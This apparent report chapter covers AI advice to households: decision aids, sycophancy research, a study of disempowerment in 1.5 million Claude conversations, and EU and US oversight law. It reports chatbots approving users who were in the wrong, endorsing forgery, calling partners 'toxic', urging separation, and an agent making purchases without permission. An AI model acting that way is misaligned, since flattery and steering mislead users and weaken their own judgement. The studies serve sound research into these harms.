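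Cochrane's latest review of decision aids, from 2024, pooled 209 randomised trials with more than 107,000 participants. *The Meaning of Screening* reports that people who used the aids scored 12 points higher on 100-point knowledge tests and were 1.94 times as likely to judge their risks accurately (95% confidence interval 1.64 to 2.34). If 30 of 100 people judged their risks accurately without an aid, about 58 would with one. People were more likely to choose in line with their own values when the aid included a values exercise.

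The reviewers found no sign that the aids increased anxiety or regret. *Clinician Needs and Requirements for a Decision Aid Navigator* makes the stronger claim that the same review found less regret. It is safer to conclude that decision aids clearly improve knowledge, while their effect on regret is less certain.

Decision aids can have weaker results for particular decisions. *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice*, a 2019 review, found that the aids may increase men's knowledge and probably make them feel slightly less conflicted. The aids had no apparent effect on whether men discussed screening with their doctor or whether they were screened.

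A decision aid can improve men's choices without changing the screening rate. If it led 10 of 100 men to decline a test they would have regretted and 10 others to accept one they wanted, the rate would stay the same although 20 men had made a better choice. But it would also stay the same if the aid changed nobody's mind. To tell these cases apart, trials have to measure whether each man's choice fits his values.

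Decision aids come as booklets, websites or face-to-face sessions, according to *Wilfully out of sight?* (2016). A chatbot could cover much of the same material and answer the woman's questions, explain what a relapse involves or ask what tiredness would stop her from doing. But a publisher can check every sentence of a booklet before a patient reads it, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer each time and may pick up hints about which answer she would like.

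### Telling people that they were right

The best evidence on this danger comes from research on quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 language models, including GPT-4o, approved of what users had done or planned to do. They then tested how such approval affects people.

One set of 2,000 questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only cases in which forum users had judged the person to be in the wrong, but the models sided with that person 51% of the time. The Decoder describes someone who hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top human answer explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

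The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. That percentage leaves out answers that took no clear side. A typical model apparently took one on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so its share of open approval among all answers was much lower:

0.47 × 1,432 / 6,560 ≈ 10%

The models still approved of a lot of forgery and deceit, but they avoided giving a verdict far more often than they gave a bad one.

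Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants to compare replies that approved of a person's behaviour with replies that disapproved. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a single reply. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

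| Experiment | Feeling in the right, after approval compared with disapproval | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply supposedly from an AI or a person (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own past conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. A friendlier tone did not change participants' judgements. People trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

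People also rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they would be more likely to return to the same adviser. Some called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair", and people who saw their adviser as more objective were more strongly affected by its approval.

The experiments had no group without advice, so it is unclear how much of the gap arose because approval made people surer of themselves and how much because criticism made them less sure. The live chat also doesn't show that people became less fair, because participants described only their own side of each conflict, and some may have been in the right and owed nobody an apology. The imagined conflicts are stronger evidence of harm because many outsiders had already judged them, although those outsiders were Reddit users with their own norms.

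These tests used older models. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next but hasn't disappeared. Better models won't change users' preference for approval, though.

### What happened in 1.5 million conversations

An AI can also take over a person's judgement without flattering them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers came from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto.

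The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't match their values. It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly counted conversations with the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

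| What the AI might distort | Example of a severe case | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | It confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 60 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only its ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 70 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 47 |

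(The moderate and mild rates are approximate and come from Anthropic's summary of the study.)

Severe cases were rare, but moderate ones were more common in conversations where values matter most. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three, as did roughly 5% of those on health. The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations. An average across all conversations is therefore a poor measure of the risk to someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner.

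In some of the worst conversations, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. In others, it repeatedly wrote messages for users to send to someone they were dating. Users had usually asked what to do or say, and they seldom objected to the answer.

The researchers found signs of actual harm in far fewer conversations. In about 0.018%, or roughly 270 of 1.5 million, someone appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once. One wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition." In another 0.048%, someone appeared to have adopted a false belief, and most of these users expressed no regret. This makes regret a seriously flawed measure of harm, since the people an AI has misled most thoroughly may be the least likely to complain.

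User ratings have the same weakness. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share fell below average when people seemed to have acted against their values, but stayed above it when they had adopted a false belief. A developer who trained a model on ratings given during the conversation would reward some advice that people later regret.

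Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will like and that developers use in training. They had it score up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite bad advice. Picking the highest-scoring answer hardly changed how often the advice was disempowering, so training with such a model would probably neither cause the problem nor fix it.

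### What a machine can't tell from a transcript

A language model rated the conversations, most of which the researchers couldn't read for privacy reasons. In a test, more than 95% of its ratings came within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all conversations except the severe ones.

The problem is worse for rare events, as with the mole app. A rate of 1 in 1,300 means about 1,150 severe cases of distorted beliefs in 1.5 million conversations. If the model wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations, about 750 of those cases would be false, nearly two-thirds of the total. The true error rate may be much lower, but that is hard to establish with a small test set. The initial filter also wrongly discarded slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations.

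A single transcript also doesn't show what happened next. Someone who sends a message and loses a friend over it may never tell the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues therefore regard their counts of actual harm as a lower limit. They also found that potential for disempowerment became more common during 2025 among conversations that users rated, but they can't tell whether Claude changed, its users changed, or users chose to rate different conversations.

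A deeper difficulty is that the scale already assumes a particular view of how an AI should advise. A conversation gets the best rating for value judgements if the AI helps users clarify their own values without imposing any judgement. Cheng and colleagues' disapproving chatbot, which told people that they had behaved badly, would score worse, even though people who talked to it were more willing to apologise. Rating advice by people's willingness to apologise would instead favour franker verdicts.

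### An adviser with the same values and another answer

But people may not always want approval. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people in Britain and the United States filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas. One was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work.

Three AI advisers answered each dilemma. For someone who valued kindness above achievement, the first recommended going to the party because it would show the friend that they cared. The second also recommended going, but for the sake of their reputation. The third recommended staying at home to prepare, because caring for a friend over many years means not wearing oneself out. Participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about such a decision.

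People chose the third adviser, who appealed to their values but argued for the option they weren't expected to choose, 40% of the time. They chose the adviser who matched both their values and their expected decision 31% of the time, and the one who matched only the decision 29% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an adviser to show them an alternative in terms they care about.

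A simpler explanation fits the results equally well. Two of the three advisers always recommended the same option, so participants who preferred it were split between two advisers, while those who preferred the other option had only one. Participants weren't asked which option they would choose themselves, and a questionnaire about values only roughly indicates that. If they preferred the unexpected option 40% of the time and picked an adviser who agreed with them, the one adviser recommending it would be chosen about 40% of the time and the other two about 30% each.

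The preference also disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks. Their willingness to use an AI at all changed more clearly, depending on what it would do. They refused all three advisers in 12% of cases when they would only consult one, 27% when it would draft a message to a friend and 38% when it would act for them. The drafting tasks differed from the others, but people considered the same six situations for consulting and acting, so the rise from 12% to 38% is fairly convincing. The choices were hypothetical, and people may let an AI do more when they are tired and a message is due.

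### Should the AI recommend anything?

A recommendation can help someone who asks for one. A woman who has spent a week worrying about her father's care may already know the arguments on both sides, so listing them again may not help her decide. People take advice from doctors and friends without losing their independence. Sharma and colleagues accept this, and say that deference does harm only if it leads to false beliefs, values that aren't the person's own, or actions the person wouldn't endorse.

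Neutrality is also hard to achieve. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval, so they left such replies out of their experiments. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who states an opinion and asks what to do next. An AI that offers suggestions without questioning the opinion in effect accepts it. If a man says that his wife is trying to humiliate him and asks how to respond, an AI that gives him a balanced list of five responses is still treating his claim as fact.

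Sometimes it is wrong for an AI to stay neutral. If a woman writes that her partner has choked her, the AI should tell her that she is in danger and how to reach help, not list the advantages and disadvantages of staying. Sharma and colleagues agree that immediate safety comes before concern for a user's autonomy in an acute crisis.

However, the AI usually knows very little about the person's life and has heard only one account of it. A friend who says "leave him" has perhaps met him, and will be there afterwards if the advice was bad. A friend's opinions about marriage also reach only a few people, whereas a popular chatbot that leans slightly towards separation could influence many couples. And because people reward approval, an AI that recommends freely may learn to recommend what they already want to do.

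Recommending an option also has no proven benefit. Most people in the UK AI Security Institute's study said they had followed GPT-4o's personal advice, but Sharma and colleagues note that the study found no lasting improvement in their well-being. Decision aids, which make no recommendation, have much better evidence behind them. But that evidence comes from medical choices with known options and outcomes, whereas nobody knows, for example, how many troubled marriages out of 100 would recover.

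The objections to recommending are strongest when the AI hides the values it has assumed. It can avoid this by making the recommendation conditional. To the woman choosing between two drugs, it could write:

> On the strong drug, about 10 in 100 people relapse within a year and 45 feel tired most days. On the mild drug, about 30 relapse and 5 feel tired. If a relapse would be more than twice as bad for you as a year of tiredness, the strong drug suits you better. Otherwise, the mild one does. What was your last relapse like, and what would you have to give up if you were tired most days?

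This helps her more than listing the evidence for and against each drug without a verdict, and it still leaves the comparison to her. If she finds a relapse about twice as bad, the two drugs are about equally good for her and she doesn't need to agonise over the choice. If she answers the questions and still asks which one to take, the AI should tell her and give the reason: "You said that a relapse would probably cost you your job, so I would lean towards the strong drug." Knowing the reason lets her object, for example by saying that she hates the job. None of the experiments described here tested this kind of advice, so we don't know whether people would use the condition or skip to the verdict.

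An AI can recommend more firmly when one option is worse by every standard the person has mentioned, because the answer is then the same however the person weighs those standards. It should be most reluctant to recommend anything when the choice depends on someone it has never heard from.

Suppose a man writes that he shouted at his partner in front of their children because she came home two hours late. He asks whether he was wrong and whether they should separate. The AI can answer the first question by saying that he had reason to worry, but that the shouting probably frightened the children and he owes them and his partner an apology. Most people would agree with that, whatever they think about marriage. Whether to separate depends more on his values, so the AI can ask whether this has happened before, whether anyone at home is afraid of him, and what he would miss if they separated.

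If he wants help with the apology, the AI could ask what he is sorry for and work from his own words, so he doesn't send her something he wouldn't say himself. Judging by Cheng and colleagues' results, he would probably rate all this lower than a reply that told him he was right.

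## What does the law require of those who offer AI advice to households?

The man who shouted at his partner may prefer a chatbot that takes his side, and a company that wants him to come back has a reason to give him one. The law could require the company to design the chatbot so that he can judge its advice. But the most detailed rules in the European Union mainly protect people from decisions that organisations make about them, and the most detailed rules in the United States depend largely on what a company says its product is for. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice at home gets much less protection.

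Suppose the parent of the feverish child lives in Dublin, where EU law applies. The parent asks a general chatbot whether the child needs a doctor, and later applies for a loan from a bank that uses an AI system to assess the application. The parent has more rights against the bank than against the chatbot's maker, although the advice about the fever could do more harm.

### Providers, deployers and everyone else

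The EU's AI Act of 2024 places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, but the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* excludes anyone who does so "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". So the chatbot's maker is a provider, the bank is a deployer, and the parent is neither.

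Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, confirms that people who use AI for purely personal purposes have none of a deployer's obligations, which spares families a lot of paperwork. But several of the Act's protections rely on a deployer to carry them out, and there is no deployer when a family uses AI at home.

The exclusion also affects relatives. The Act states that using an AI system may affect people other than the deployer (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 13*). But the son who approved a setting of 12°C from his hotel has no duties as a deployer, so the Act gives the grandmother in the cold house no claim against him.

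### Human oversight of high-risk systems

Article 14 comes closest to ensuring that a person makes the final decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

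The parent needs all of these abilities, but Article 14 describes them as abilities of people assigned to oversight, a job that the bank can give to an employee but nobody gives to a parent.

The chatbot may not be high-risk either. An AI system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes credit assessment and employment. The classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, as stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company that sells a chatbot for general questions may therefore avoid the duties for high-risk systems even if thousands of parents ask it about fevers. If the company sold the same chatbot for diagnosing children, it would probably be a medical device.

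Even then, it is unclear how much Article 14 would help the parent. It lets the provider build oversight measures into the product or leave them to the deployer. Only built-in measures can work in a home, so a strict reading would require the provider to include them. But the list of abilities is written for systems supplied to a deployer, and the text doesn't settle what happens without one.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties for uses listed in Annex III were due to begin on 2 August 2026 but now begin on 2 December 2027. Those for medical devices and other regulated products begin on 2 August 2028.

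Most systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that launched a diagnostic app in July 2028 could avoid Article 14 for as long as it made no significant changes to the app's design. The exemption probably wouldn't last long for a company that replaced its chatbot's underlying model every few months.

### Disclosure and manipulation

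Two other parts of the Act do cover the parent. Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that they must do so from the start of the first interaction, unless the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

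The rule matters more on a pharmacy's website, where a customer might take the chatbot for a pharmacist, than on ChatGPT, which users already know is an AI. The Commission expects the notice to help people adjust their trust, but in the experiments on quarrels, replies were no less influential when people thought an AI had written them. The notice also doesn't show the parent whether an answer is right.

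Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025. According to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, the ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. In both cases, it applies only if the system has the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the purpose as protecting people's ability to make their own decisions.

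If a care app detected that Joan forgets what she has bought and used this to sell her the same expensive contract three times, that might well break the ban. Ordinary sycophancy is less clearly covered. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #24* reports that the Commission may not count merely incidental manipulation. A chatbot that agrees with the man because users reward agreement may change what he does, but its maker may never have intended that. A company that knew about the effect and left it in place would presumably have a weaker defence.

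Giving a parent wrong advice about a fever through an honest mistake breaks neither rule. The parent might have a claim under consumer-protection or product-safety law, which the AI Act leaves in place. The Act's provision on AI literacy won't help, because it covers people who work for providers and deployers, not their customers. The Omnibus also weakened that provision.

### Decisions that organisations make

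If the bank refuses the loan, the parent may be able to ask why. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank must then explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

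*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively. AlgoSoc expects the right to have limited practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with an older right in data-protection law. The right doesn't help in the fever example, because no deployer decided that the child should stay at home.

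| Part of the AI Act | Parent asks a general chatbot | Bank uses AI to assess a loan | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5, manipulation | Yes | Yes | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 50, notice that it is an AI | Yes, unless obvious | Only if the AI talks to the parent | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 14, human oversight | Not unless the chatbot is high-risk | Yes, through the bank's staff | 2 December 2027 for the loan |
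| Article 86, explanation | No | Yes, if the decision meets the conditions | See below |

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86 itself, which is in Chapter IX, because it postponed only parts of Chapter III. But Article 86 depends on the classification of high-risk systems, which the Omnibus did postpone, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the article before December 2027.

### When is human involvement meaningful?

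The older right comes from Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. It protects people from being subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Secure Privacy lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Decisions that use health data must meet a further condition.

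An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", according to EU guidelines quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data-protection authority (AEPD). If an employee routinely applies the automated result and has no real influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

Legiscope suggests asking whether the employee makes an independent assessment, has the authority to overturn the result, and does so in non-trivial cases. Working conditions can be more revealing than the number of overturned decisions, which isn't conclusive. For example, an employee who has to approve 200 loan decisions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.

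A parent who accepts everything a chatbot suggests has the authority to refuse but makes no independent assessment. The law would not accept that kind of review from a bank. But Article 22 doesn't apply to the parent, because it requires an actual decision about someone, not just a recommendation, as Burns Media explains.

The line between giving advice and making a decision isn't always clear. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the score plays a determining role in whether a lender agrees to a contract. So a company that advises a bank may fall under Article 22. But the ruling concerns scores that one organisation produces and another acts on in dealing with a person. Extending it to advice that people follow themselves would be a large step.

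### American rules on medical software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016, Congress exempted certain software that supports medical decisions. CITI Program, which trains researchers, describes four criteria for the exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from recognised kinds of medical information, support the clinician's decision rather than drive it, and let the clinician understand the reasons for its advice.

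The exemption covers only software for professionals. Software that supports the decisions of patients or caregivers is generally a device. Evidence on explanations gives this distinction some support, since lay people judging moles followed written reasons they couldn't check.

The FDA once proposed to be lenient with some low-risk tools for patients and caregivers, but dropped this from its final guidance in 2022, according to Arnold & Porter (2022). In January 2026, it loosened its approach to professional tools and will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a health care provider, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), says only that existing policies continue to apply to software aimed at patients or caregivers.

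The FDA has not checked every chatbot that gives medical advice, though a parent might assume it has. OpenAI markets ChatGPT Health as a product that neither diagnoses nor screens for symptoms. *AI in Medicine*, from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, suggests that OpenAI was trying to keep the product from being defined as a medical device, and argues that a maker's claims about intended use aren't enough to escape regulation. The FDA's commissioner takes a more relaxed view in Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*, saying that software "simply providing information" doesn't need FDA regulation unless its maker claims that it is medical grade.

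That distinction is hard to apply to a conversation. A list of the signs of laboured breathing is information, but "he can stay at home tonight" is advice about one child, and a chatbot can give both in the same answer.

In June 2026, UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it calls the first medical-device software to use language models to communicate with patients (McGuireWoods, *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, 2026). Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* attributes the clearance to keeping the language model out of the decision. Clinicians set up UpDoc's agents and connect them to patients' records, so its users have a professional involved, unlike most people who ask a general chatbot.

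### State laws and lawsuits

American states have filled some of the gap, mostly for mental health and false credentials. Steptoe reports that Illinois banned AI-provided therapy in August 2025 and that Rhode Island followed in June 2026. According to Cure, a health-innovation organisation, California's AB 489 took effect in January 2026 and forbids AI products to suggest, through their wording or design, that they hold a medical licence. That law could stop a chatbot from calling itself a paediatrician, but none of these rules would make its advice about a fever more accurate.

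Pennsylvania sued the chatbot company Character.AI in May for practising medicine without a licence. The state alleges that the company's chatbots posed as licensed psychiatrists and that one gave an invalid licence number. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, has ordered seven makers of companion chatbots to hand over information.

A Florida man's lawsuit against OpenAI is closer to the parent's situation. He says ChatGPT told him to "wait it out" when he had a pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot in the lungs. Rock Health's *Doctor Who?* describes his argument that a doctor who gave similar advice could face a malpractice claim. OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT Health is meant to support professional care, not replace it. The case could help decide who is responsible when a person chooses to follow such advice.

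### Blame without control

Critics of human oversight worry that a company can name a person as the decision-maker and so make them responsible for mistakes they had little chance of catching. Google already does this with purchases that its Chrome agent makes without permission. If a company relied on people who approved commands as the programmers in Anthropic's experiment did, those people would stop about 14 of every 100 dangerous commands and be blamed for the other 86. Training people about automation bias isn't enough to solve this, since it only partly protected Skitka's participants.

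*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours a proposal by Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms. Green wants institutions to justify and evaluate an AI system before using it, and to submit it to democratic review, instead of relying on an individual to catch its errors. That could work for a benefits office, but no institution chooses a family's chatbot, so the provider would have to take on the equivalent duties.

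Supporters of oversight rules can reply that the law can go beyond naming a person and also require the provider to build in the means of control and show that they work. Article 14 goes some way towards this for high-risk systems. But *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that defining when oversight is effective, or when overseers understand a system's limits well enough, is still difficult. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a report that the EU's data-protection supervisor published in September 2025 on practical safeguards and flawed assumptions about human oversight, but that report isn't legally binding.

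A test for a family health chatbot could borrow from the experiments on reliance. The provider might give 400 parents a written case in which the chatbot wrongly advises them to keep a very sick child at home. If 240 of them rejected the advice, the rate would be 60%, with a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 400) ≈ 0.048

The provider would also have to report how often parents rejected correct advice. Comparing these parents with a separate group who did not have the chatbot would show whether parents were better off with it.

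After such a test, a company would expect four in ten parents to miss the mistake, so it could hardly call a parent careless for missing it. It would also have a reason to change the design, for example by having the chatbot ask how alert the child is before giving any advice. The test would cost money, and the company would have to repeat it when a new model changed how the chatbot behaved. Parents who read about an invented child might also be calmer than parents whose own child is sick. None of the rules described here clearly requires the maker of a general chatbot to run such a test.
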